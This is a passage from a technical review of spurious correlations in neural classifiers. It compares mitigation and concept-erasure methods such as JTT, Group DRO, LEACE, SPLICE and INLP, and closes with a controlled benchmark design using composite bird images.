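| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 81.0% | 77.5% |

All four inference methods did worse than ERM. Last-layer retraining did better than ERM because it does not depend on timing, but it needs group labels for the balanced set. In the staircase network, refitting the last layer raised the average weight on core neurons from 1.8 times to 17 times the average weight on spurious neurons.

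These results may overstate the problem for people who fine-tune pretrained networks. On simpler image tasks, Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks were much less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature than networks trained from random weights.

### Slow and fast spurious features in photographs

Joshi and colleagues tested the timing assumption on pretrained networks as part of a study in which they trained over 5,000 models to evaluate eight mitigation methods on five vision datasets. They define a spurious feature as fast if it varies little, such as balls that are always white, and slow if it varies more, such as balls of any colour.

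The SpuCoSun dataset has four scene classes: recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure. An image generator added an object to each photograph. In 98.5% of each class's training images, the object comes from the category linked to that class. In the fast version, each category contains one kind of object, so recreational scenes usually have a golf ball. In the slow version, each category contains three kinds, so the object may also be a basketball or tennis ball. The images are otherwise identical, and in both versions the network still learns the objects before the scenes.

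The table gives worst-group accuracy. PDE, which the earlier comparisons did not include, trains first on a small balanced subset and then gradually adds the remaining data.

| Method | Group labels used | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | Tuning only | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | Tuning only | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | Tuning only | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| SSA | Validation set | 68.7% | 66.0% |
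| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Group balancing | Training set | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| PDE | Training set | 67.6% | 66.0% |

The slow feature did less harm to ERM but was harder for JTT and SPARE to remove. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that group inference misassigned more minority examples to the majority group when the feature was slow. On average, the three group-inference methods almost matched the three methods trained with group labels on the fast version (64.7% against 65.0%) but scored about 6 points lower on the slow one (61.3% against 67.7%).

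With the slow spurious feature, JTT scored 7.7 points lower, well beyond the variation between runs, and SPARE scored 4.1 points lower, which is probably a real drop too. EIIL scored 1.5 points higher, which is within its run-to-run variation. EIIL, which in this study passes its inferred groups to Group DRO, did as well as Group DRO with the true groups. Slow spurious features therefore seem to harm methods that rely on early predictions or errors, but not necessarily every method that infers groups. One possible reason is that EIIL searches for the split its first model is most sensitive to, though the study did not test this.

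### More groups and more classes

The same study compared datasets with different numbers of groups and classes. The last column shows the gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over the eight mitigation methods.

| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, best method | Mean gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 80.1% | 91.6% | 6.9 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 78.7% | 91.0% | 3.4 |
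| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 56.8% | 84.3% | 12.7 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 39.0% | 70.1% | 13.0 |
| SpuCoSun, slow | 4 | 16 | 29.3% | 69.9% | 15.1 |

The gap grew with the number of groups. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit many minority groups at once. On SpuCoSun, Group DRO also gave very different weights to minority groups of equal size within the same class, so it probably overfitted some of them. Simple group balancing had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on every dataset except CelebA.

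More classes made it harder to maintain average accuracy. UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals both have eight groups, but methods with better worst-group accuracy tended to have worse average accuracy only on SpuCoAnimals, which has more classes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that with more classes, it matters more which minority examples get extra weight, because typical examples teach the network what the class looks like and outliers may not.

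Concept variation could also explain part of this result. The SpuCoAnimals classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and each covers many different-looking animals. ERM's average accuracy was only 75.8% on SpuCoAnimals, compared with 97.8% on Waterbirds, even though most images in the weighted average have the usual background. The classes therefore seem to be hard. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that changing the number of groups or classes also changes other things. They also used networks pretrained with CLIP for their own datasets and on ImageNet for the others.

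### Scoring core and spurious difficulty separately

If varied classes need typical examples, scoring each example's difficulty might help to choose them. Many researchers already use such scores to select a small training set. One such score, EL2N, measures how far a network's predictions are from the correct label early in training. Fazla and Hashemi argue that these scores mostly track the spurious feature. Under their condition for early training, the expected loss is below ln 2, the loss of a coin flip, for every majority example and above it for every minority example. An ordinary waterbird on land then gets a higher difficulty score than a strange-looking one on water.

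The two kinds of difficulty need different treatment. *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* (Mulchandani and Kim, 2025) found that a few training examples can cause much of a model's reliance on a spurious feature. Fazla and Hashemi describe these as examples with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature. A single difficulty score would rate them as easy.

Their own method, TCSL-CS, computes two scores:

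1. Train a biased model, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss. An example's average loss during this training is its spurious score.
2. Freeze that model and train a second one to predict what the first leaves unexplained. The average loss in this stage is the core score.
3. Use the losses from the first stage to split the data into likely minority and majority examples.
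4. Select the likely minority examples first, then fill the remaining places with majority examples chosen by core score.

They then trained an ordinary network on the selected tenth of the data. The table compares its worst-group accuracy with that of networks trained on a tenth chosen in other ways. UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
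|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, balanced classes | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Lowest EL2N scores | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Highest EL2N scores | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random, balanced by true group | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| TCSL-CS | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds and the coloured digits, the examples with the highest EL2N scores were far better training data than a random sample, as expected if the score picks out minority examples. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, they were much worse. The hardest examples in those two datasets may be hard for other reasons, such as an unusual appearance, so the claim that difficulty scores mostly track the spurious feature holds better on some datasets than on others.

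TCSL-CS did well on all four datasets without group labels. But on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, a random sample balanced by true group did about as well, which suggests that most of the gain there came from balancing the groups rather than from the core score. The core score may have contributed more on MetaShift, where TCSL-CS was 9 points ahead.

For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest core scores, the core scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with difficulty scores from a network trained on birds alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the images differently.

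The method also has two weaknesses when a class is varied. First, its initial stage assumes that the network learns the spurious feature early, an assumption that failed for staircases and for JTT on SpuCoSun. Second, when the user keeps a larger share of the data, the method selects the majority examples with the lowest core scores, which may remove rare subtypes. Worst-group accuracy would not reveal that loss if the groups were defined only by label and background.

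### Signs that variation is the main obstacle

One sign of this problem is low accuracy on rare subtypes within a single group. If a model recognizes ducks on water but not pelicans on water, the water cannot explain the difference. Wrong labels or too few training images of a subtype could also cause the errors, so both are worth checking before attributing the errors to the subtype's appearance.

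When nobody has labelled the subtypes, clustering the network's features can suggest them. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) explains why this can work. If two subtypes had identical features, the model would be equally accurate on both, so a large accuracy gap implies that the features differ. In practice, standard clustering often missed small clusters, which are frequently the rare subtypes with low accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results with a simple clustering method. Among X-rays of collapsed lungs, chest drains appeared in 17% of the higher-error cluster and 84% of the lower-error cluster, but the method hardly separated the subtypes of bone and joint X-rays. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages results over several random starts to make the discovered subgroups more reliable, and compares them with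 groups based on recorded details such as age and sex.

Another sign is that many errors remain even when a method has the true group labels. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish errors due to imbalance, which group labels can help correct, from inherent hardness, the lowest worst-subtype error that any model could achieve. On four image tasks, Group DRO with the true subtype labels reduced the worst-subtype error by an average of 51%, compared with 22% for their own method, GEORGE, which runs Group DRO on clusters. The error that remained with true labels may not all be inherent hardness, since a subtype with few images can stay difficult until the model has seen more of them.

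Training on data without the spurious correlation gives a useful upper limit on the accuracy to expect from a mitigation method. Qiu and colleagues' network distinguished cats from dogs only 85% of the time when trained this way, so a method that reached 80% would have little left to gain. If the limit is low and rises when the user adds images of new subtypes, but not more images of common ones, variation within the class is the likely cause of the low limit.

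Direct evidence on concept variation is still missing. Joshi and colleagues varied the spurious objects but left the core classes unchanged. Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of a function, not the variety within a class, and the medical results don't separate the effect of varied appearance from those of rarity and label quality. A direct test would train each mitigation method on versions of the same dataset with, say, two, five or twenty species per class, while keeping the number of images, the accuracy of the labels and the strength of the background correlation constant.

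## Overlap between spurious and core features

A classifier can also be hard to repair because its spurious feature resembles the core one. Yang and colleagues suspected this was the problem with can openers, whose metal parts look like the metal of a can. A method that suppresses the spurious feature may then weaken the core one too.

Spurious and core features can overlap in the image, where they occupy the same pixels or share a colour or texture, or in the representation, where the network encodes them along similar directions. These two kinds of overlap have different remedies. Both are distinct from correlation in the data, which means that the features tend to occur together. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird and the background are strongly correlated but mostly occupy different pixels. Overlap and correlation are also distinct from how early a network learns each feature.

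### Removing one of two similar directions

Many removal methods treat a feature as a direction in the network's representation. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of the core and spurious features, and let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Then ρ is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical.

An orthogonal projection subtracts from every representation its component along v. Applied to the core direction itself, it leaves u − ρv, and

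$$\|u-\rho v\|^2=1-\rho^2$$

is the share of the core direction's squared length that survives.

An oblique projection removes v and leaves u unchanged, but it stretches some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²). A linear map that sends v to zero and u to itself must also send u − ρv to u, which stretches a vector of length √(1 − ρ²) to length 1.

| Cosine ρ | Core direction left by orthogonal projection (squared length) | Smallest possible amplification with oblique projection |
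|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.1 |

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that an oblique projection can reach this bound but not beat it. If the two directions are identical or exactly opposite, no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

The oblique projection preserves the size of the core signal but also amplifies noise. With only these two directions and equal noise in every direction, the ratio of core signal to noise is the same after either projection.

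### INLP, LEACE and SPLICE

In practice the true directions are unknown, so linear concept erasure estimates them from labelled examples. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats both steps until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) removes a concept in one step. A linear classifier trained in the usual way, for example by logistic regression, learns nothing about a concept if every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with it. LEACE finds the matrix that makes these covariances zero while changing the representations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept, it removes a single direction.

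LEACE takes no account of the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition and call the result SPLICE. With Σ_xz for the covariance between representation and concept, and Σ_xy for the covariance between representation and task label, SPLICE requires

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz}=0,\qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy}=\Sigma_{xy}$$

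The first condition removes the concept, and the second preserves the covariance with the label. SPLICE uses the matrix that changes the representations least while satisfying both conditions.

The paper also proves a theorem that limits the value of this extra condition. Two projections that remove the same subspace lead to exactly the same predictions if the user then fits a new linear classifier without regularization, using a loss with a unique minimum. An invertible linear map converts one projection's output into the other's, so the new weights can compensate for any difference. LEACE and SPLICE remove the same subspace, so they lose the same amount of information.

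The choice between them matters when people refit the classifier with a penalty on large weights, because a core feature that the projection has shrunk needs larger weights. It also matters when they keep the old classifier, as they usually do with language models, whose final layer takes a lot of compute to retrain.

Holstege and colleagues tested both situations. They fine-tuned a network to recognize biographies of professors and then erased information about the subject's gender. As the correlation between profession and gender in the training data became stronger, SPLICE outperformed LEACE in average and worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data. They refitted the classifier with a penalty, and their theorem implies that SPLICE's advantage depends on that penalty.

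For the second situation, they edited the last layer of several Llama language models without retraining. The prompts mentioned professions. Each profession had one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is by definition, as with "waiter" and "waitress". The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" were multiplied when a score rose by one unit, so 1 means no effect.

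| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLICE | Definition: original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed most of the stereotype effect. LEACE also weakened the effect of the definition, most of all in Llama 3. SPLICE keeps a covariance constant, but it still changed how strongly the definition affected the models' behaviour, raising the effect by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and lowering it by 29% in Llama 3. Holstege and colleagues say they have no theory of when SPLICE should outperform LEACE, and that it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

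### How correlated data tilts the estimated direction

Erasure can damage the core feature even when the network encodes the two features along perpendicular directions. Suppose a representation has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background. The bird coordinate is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. The background coordinate is +1 for water and −1 for land. The two classes are equally common, and 95% of birds appear on the matching background.

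The covariance with the background is then 1 for the background coordinate and 0.9 for the bird coordinate, because the bird predicts the background so well. LEACE and SPLICE both have to remove the direction (0.9, 1), which points almost as much towards the bird as towards the background. All that remains is a multiple of

$$\text{bird}-0.9\times\text{background}$$

This number averages 0.1 for waterbirds on water and 1.9 for waterbirds on land. The accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

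| Classifier | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier on the training data, no erasure | 99.7% | 89.7% |
| After erasing the direction estimated from all the data | 57.9% | over 99.9% |
| After erasing the direction estimated within one class | 97.7% | 97.7% |

After erasure, the majority groups have the lowest accuracy, instead of the minority groups. This happens because erasure requires zero covariance with the background. In any number of dimensions, a linear score that meets this requirement must separate the two classes 19 times as widely in the minority images as in the majority images. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the noise.

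The last row of the table shows the remedy, which is to compare images within one class. Among waterbirds alone, the bird coordinate varies only by noise, so the difference between those on water and those on land points along the true background direction. Delzer and Bender also advise estimating a confounding concept from examples of a single class, since the direction otherwise mixes confounding and causal concepts. The drawback, as with measuring dependence within each class, is that the estimate uses few minority images.

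Erasure is safer when the data contain no such correlation. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about language from embeddings of Swiss court summaries, each written in two languages. Erasure improved the matching of summaries with their translations in every test except one, where matching was already perfect. Pairing the summaries makes language nearly independent of a case's content, which is probably why erasure did so little damage.

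### Evidence from INLP and concept directions

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) describes a related failure in INLP. INLP trains a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a concept from a representation, and uses it to choose what to remove. The paper proves that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on the task's features even when the concept's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. If the task features also predict the concept correctly for the examples closest to the probe's decision boundary, using them widens the margin. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the task and concept features or deletes part of the task features.

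To test this, they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the concept. They trained each classifier on examples with a single value of the concept, so a good removal method should not have changed its predictions. In a synthetic task, the classifier detected number words, and the concept was sentence length. INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to 50%, and did so faster when the task and concept were more strongly correlated. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, the classifier also ended up guessing at random unless the correlation was zero.

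Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In the synthetic task, when label and concept agreed in 80% of examples, changing the sentence length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points by the time accuracy began to drop. INLP had turned a classifier that did not use length into one that did. LEACE removes only one direction for a yes-or-no concept, so it avoids the gradual collapse, but correlated data can still tilt that direction.

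Another approach estimates several directions together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with concept activation vectors, which point from the activations of images without a concept to those of images with it. In CelebA, the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" are similar because the two often occur together. The researchers added a loss that penalizes any cosine other than zero between different vectors:

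$$\|CC^{\top}-I\|^2$$

Each row of C is one vector, and I is the identity matrix.

They then put a timestamp on 40% of the blond images and 0.5% of the others, and added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector made the classifier slightly more accurate when every test image had a timestamp, but much less accurate on clean images. When they removed the adjusted vector instead, the classifier did well on both test sets. The adjustment covered 42 concepts, including hair colour, so the improvement may not have come from separating the timestamp from the box.

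The penalty corrects the estimated directions but leaves the network unchanged. If the network itself encodes two concepts along a shared direction, forcing the vectors apart will leave part of the unwanted concept in place. Too strong a penalty produces vectors that are perpendicular but no longer detect their concepts, so Erogullari and colleagues monitor how well each vector still separates images with and without its concept.

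*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) likewise estimates the spurious and task directions together. As the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.9 in one set of tests, worst-group accuracy fell from 80.8% to 68.4% with ERM but only from 81.5% to 80.3% with this method. Holstege and colleagues note that the method no longer guarantees that a linear classifier cannot predict the spurious concept. Giving up that guarantee may be worthwhile for robustness, because a representation that identifies birds perfectly should still predict 95% of the backgrounds in skewed data.

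### Nonlinear erasure

A representation can contain all the information about a concept even if a linear classifier cannot predict the concept from it. In the two-coordinate example without noise, the remaining number is ±0.1 for majority images and ±1.9 for minority images. Logistic regression cannot learn the background from this number because its average is zero on both backgrounds. But each of the four values occurs on only one background, so a more flexible classifier could recover the background every time.

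Nonlinear methods try to close this gap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to make its output statistically independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original representation from that output and the concept label. Good reconstruction shows that the encoder has kept everything else. On biographies covering 28 professions, when a classifier could guess gender from the erased representation only about 56% of the time, another could still identify the profession about 74% of the time. With Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at the same level of erasure.

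The theory assumes that the information to be kept is independent of the concept to be erased. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are otherwise incompatible. The same conflict arises between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. In *MANCE*, Avitan (2026) tries to limit the damage to correlated concepts by keeping each edited representation close to those that natural inputs produce, but this does not remove the conflict.

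### Spurious features that a prediction needs

Removing a spurious feature can also be the wrong goal. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature changed, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

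A director's name in a film review has low values of both. Replacing "Spielberg" does not change whether the review is positive, so a model should ignore the name. Adding the word "not" to an arbitrary sentence does not guarantee a contradiction, but deleting it from "The differential will not grow" can change the correct answer, so a model should use the word together with its context. Researchers call both features spurious, although "not" is part of the evidence for the label.

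To test the difference, Joshi, Pan and He used INLP on RoBERTa-large, a language model fine-tuned for MultiNLI. They compared the share of words that the two sentences have in common, which is often necessary for the answer, with an artificial "!!" at the end of the second sentence, which is irrelevant. They first balanced the training data so that neither feature predicted the label.

Removing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the minority group, while removing the punctuation had little effect. The data were balanced, so a correlation with the label cannot explain the difference. The paper's explanation is that the model needs patterns that combine word overlap with other features, and erasing word overlap destroys those patterns too. The drop came after about 300 rounds of INLP, which had removed about 300 of the representation's 1,024 dimensions, so the amount removed may have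 contributed.

Balancing has limits here too. A model trained only on sentence pairs with high word overlap and balanced labels did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. Recognizing that it follows can require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, which a model rarely learns from pairs with many shared words. The corresponding test with punctuation showed no large difference. When a feature is necessary for the task, a user needs examples that combine it with other features in rarer ways, rather than a representation that removes it.

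Backgrounds in Waterbirds are irrelevant to the label, since moving a bird to another background does not change its species. But negation in MultiNLI is often necessary to determine the label, so methods that work on Waterbirds may hurt performance there.

### Removing a redundant feature

Removing a spurious feature can increase a model's error even when the core features are left untouched. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with two core features, z₁ and z₂. The target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some constant α. The spurious feature is redundant because z₁ and z₂ determine it.

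There is only one training example, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, this is a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it is a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which has a sum of squares of 2 instead of 4. The prediction is then

$$z_1+s=2z_1+\alpha z_2$$

The table shows the predictions for a new example with z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, where the right answer is 2.

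| α | Prediction with s | Prediction without s | Effect of removing s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Error rises from 0 to 2 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | Error falls from 4 to 2 |

Removing s raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4, because the training example contains no information about z₂ and using s happens to give a good guess. Khani and Liang proved that knowing the spurious feature is balanced against the target, or that the two depend on different core features, is not enough to determine whether removal helps. That also depends on how the core features vary in the training and test data.

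They then trained small networks on 1,000 CelebA photographs to predict whether a person wears lipstick, with and without a label for earrings as an extra input.

| Group | Share of images | With earring label | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

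Removal lowered average accuracy by one point but raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points, so it succeeded by the measure that most work on spurious correlations uses. The earrings remained visible in the photographs, so the experiment tests the removal of an input label and provides little evidence about erasing a visual feature. In a similar test with pairs of digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew.

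Unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the model with the earring label to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without the earring label on those photographs. Average accuracy was 83.2%, and the earrings-only group stayed at 58.7%.

### Opposed features and hidden signals

Samanta and colleagues studied the extreme case in which the cosine is −1. They used a small autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They fixed two features, A and B, in opposite directions and tried to remove B. Each feature was present in 10% of the inputs.

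Projecting out B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.0203 to 0.0457, and LEACE raised it to 0.0440. Always outputting zero would give an error of about 0.041, so neither edit left a usable reconstruction of A. This matches the calculation, since 1 − ρ² is zero.

Training the model to keep its output for B near zero, with the compression step fixed, left the error on A unchanged. This hid B without removing it, because the output layer replaces negative values with zero and training had pushed the signal for B below zero. Restoring a single number, the output's original bias, raised the AUC for detecting B from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815. Recovery was incomplete, with the output detecting 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

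When the compression step could also change during training, restoring the bias no longer worked, and a linear probe scored 0.511, near chance. A probe made of decision trees still scored 0.72, but adding a little noise to the representation lowered that to about 0.50, so the remaining signal was present but weak.

The study used synthetic features in a tiny model, and restoring the bias requires a copy of the model saved before the suppression. It is still a clear counterexample to the common inferences that a feature is gone if it doesn't show in the output or if a linear probe fails to detect it.

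### Overlap in the image

If the spurious feature occupies its own part of the image, a user can mask or replace that part before the network combines it with other features. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether this is possible by comparing heatmaps from the model under study, a model trained for the same task on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the spurious attribute. Regions where the first model agrees with the attribute model, after accounting for the balanced one, count as shortcut regions. A corresponding calculation finds the task regions.

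On CelebA, the task regions were mostly hair and the shortcut regions were lower in the picture. On Waterbirds, the task regions were near the centre, where the birds are, and the shortcut regions were spread out. On Camelyon17, where the hospital is the spurious feature, both kinds of region were spread over the whole image. On ISIC2019, a set of skin lesion photographs, some shortcut regions were close to the lesion or overlapped it.

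Achara and colleagues then masked an eighth of each image. Masking task regions usually did the most damage, as expected if the maps are right. Masking shortcut regions often preserved average accuracy, but it widened the gap between the best and worst groups on Camelyon17 and, with a ResNet, on ISIC2019. The paper attributes this to weaker separation between task and shortcut regions. But the gap also grew on Waterbirds, where the regions are easier to tell apart, so clear separation does not guarantee that masking will help. Masked patches are also unfamiliar to the network, which could itself affect the results.

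The method needs balanced training data and attribute labels, and a user who has those can train on them directly. On Waterbirds, the balanced ResNet had a gap of 3 points between its best and worst groups, compared with 24 for the model under study. The maps are therefore more useful for diagnosis than for repair.

### Measuring overlap before choosing a method

The correlation in the data is the easiest to measure, because it requires only counting the examples in each group. It should be measured first, because it distorts the other measurements. In the two-coordinate example, the difference between the average waterbird and the average landbird has a cosine of 0.99 with the difference between the average water image and the average land image, even though the true directions are perpendicular.

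To measure overlap in the representation, a user should estimate the background direction within one class and the bird direction on one background, then compute the cosine between them. Two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional representation typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so a value of 0.3 would be a real overlap if both directions are estimated from enough images. Repeating the calculation on random halves of the data shows how stable the cosine is. The cosine also depends on how the representation is scaled. Holstege and colleagues note that directions can be perpendicular before whitening and overlap afterward, because whitening rescales the representation so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

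| Finding | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| The correct label changes when the feature changes | Keep the feature and add examples of its rarer combinations |
| Features correlated in the data, cosine near 0 within groups | Balance the groups, or estimate the direction within a class before erasing it |
| High cosine within groups | Keep the representation and refit the last layer on balanced data; if that fails, train new features |
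| Separate regions in the image | Replace the spurious region with varied content and retrain |
| Same region, colour or texture | Collect examples in which the two features differ |

A probe can help check the result, but a linear probe that finds nothing shows only that linear classifiers of that kind could not learn the feature from the available examples. The feature may still be present in a nonlinear form, as the decision trees showed, or the probe may have had too little data. Only statistical independence would guarantee that no classifier could detect the feature, and no finite set of failed probes can prove independence.

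A probe that still predicts the background may be relying on the bird type, which correlates with the background, so the probe should be trained and tested within one bird class. Even then, success shows only that the features contain information about the background, and the classifier may not use it. Last-layer retraining, for example, works by leaving that information in the features and giving it little weight.

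Kumar and colleagues measure reliance more directly with a spuriousness score. They compare a classifier's accuracy on the minority groups with that of a clean classifier, trained on examples that all have the same value of the spurious feature:

$$\left|\,1-\frac{\text{minority accuracy}}{\text{minority accuracy of the clean classifier}}\,\right|$$

If the clean classifier gets 90% and the repaired one 72%, the score is 0.2. In the synthetic task, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the feature in the input. On Waterbirds, the clean classifier would have to learn from images with water backgrounds, which include 184 landbirds, because the images with land backgrounds include only 56 waterbirds. A weak clean classifier makes every method look better than it is.

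## Testing a method one condition at a time

Scarce counterexamples, wrong labels, varied classes and overlapping features often occur in the same dataset. When a mitigation method fails there, a user cannot tell from its final accuracy which of them caused the failure, as the can opener experiment showed. The user has to build the data and change one condition at a time to separate their effects.

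### The framework of Wiles and colleagues

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, provided the model for this kind of test. They describe each image x by a list of attributes y¹ to y^K, such as shape and colour, and treat one of them as the label. The joint probability is then a product:

$$p(y^{1:K},x)=p(y^{1:K})\;p(x\mid y^{1:K})$$

The first factor is how common each combination of attributes is, and the second is what images with that combination look like. A distribution shift changes only the first factor. In the test data, all combinations are equally common. The training data can differ from this in five ways:

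| Condition | Training data | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | All examples in which label and attribute match, plus N from the uncorrelated distribution | N |
| Low-data drift | Only N examples of some attribute values | N |
| Unseen data | No examples of those values | Nothing |
| Label noise | Low-data drift with N = 10 | Share of wrong labels |
| Dataset size | Low-data drift with the rare examples at 0.1% | Total number of examples |

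The researchers compared 19 methods on six image datasets. They used five random seeds for each setting and trained more than 85,000 models. Four of the datasets show simple shapes or toys. The other two are Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, and iWildCam, which contains photographs of wild animals taken by fixed cameras.

No method was best under every condition. Under spurious correlation, the most consistent gains came from a generative network that redraws each training image with a different value of the attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best under low-data drift but did not help with the spurious correlation in Camelyon17. Random colour changes were essential on two of the shape datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where colour presumably carries information about the cells. Results also depended on which attribute was the label. Methods differed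 in how well they recognized shapes in unseen colours, but every method was almost perfect when the researchers made colour the label and left out some shapes.

JTT did not consistently beat the baseline, but this is weak evidence against it because Wiles and colleagues fixed its extra weight at 20 and its first stage at half the training time, and both settings strongly affect JTT. The paper also describes the baseline networks as oversampling the rarer parts of the data, which would make them harder to beat than plain ERM.

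The ranking of methods stayed fairly stable as the labels became noisier. However, the researchers varied noise and dataset size only under low-data drift, so they did not test settings where a method has to tell wrong labels from examples that break a spurious correlation. JTT later collapsed in such a setting.

Later studies tested more conditions, but none varied scarcity, noise, variety and overlap on the same images. SubpopBench added text and medical data and removed the group labels. Joshi and colleagues varied how quickly networks learn the spurious feature, and compared datasets with more groups and classes. Oh and colleagues combined label noise with a spurious correlation, and the UrbanCars study combined two shortcuts.

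### A worked design

Testing a method one condition at a time requires images whose core and spurious features the user controls. One option is to cut birds out of photographs, as in Waterbirds, and paste them onto random backgrounds. The user then adds a half-transparent patch as the spurious feature, striped for most landbirds and dotted for most waterbirds. A patch is more useful here than a background because the user can move it onto the bird.

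In the base setting, there are 10,000 training images, equally divided between the two classes. Each class has two species, the labels are correct, and the patch sits beside the bird. It has the usual pattern in 95% of the images, which leaves 500 minority images. Four conditions then vary:

| Condition | Base | Harder levels | Held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority images | 500 | 200, 50, 10 | Total number of images |
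| Wrong labels | 0% | 5%, 10%, 30% | True group sizes |
| Species per class | 2 | 5, 10, 20 | Images per class |
| Share of the patch that covers the bird | 0% | 25%, 50%, 100% | Size and transparency of the patch |

Each of these changes brings another with it, so some settings need a companion:

- **Minority images.** Cutting the minority from 500 to 50 also makes the correlation stronger. A set with 50 minority images among 1,000 has the original 5% share, so comparing it with the base setting shows the effect of having less data at the same correlation.
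- **Wrong labels.** Uniform noise and noise concentrated in one minority group do different damage, so the user should test both. The validation labels should stay correct. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of noise on training with its effect on the choice of settings.
- **Species.** More species per class means fewer images of each. A second series should keep the number of images per species constant and let the dataset grow.
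- **Overlap.** A patch on the bird hides part of it and makes the task harder for every method. The user should also measure the cosine between the two features within groups, because moving the patch may not change the overlap in the representation.

The test set should have correct labels and the same species, with about 2,000 images in each of the four groups. Producing that many takes little work when the images are composites, but the test birds must come from photographs that do not appear in training.

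At the base setting, ERM should fail clearly on the minority groups, and a method given the true group labels should do much better. If either does not hold, the patch is too weak or too strong, and we will learn little from the rest of the test.

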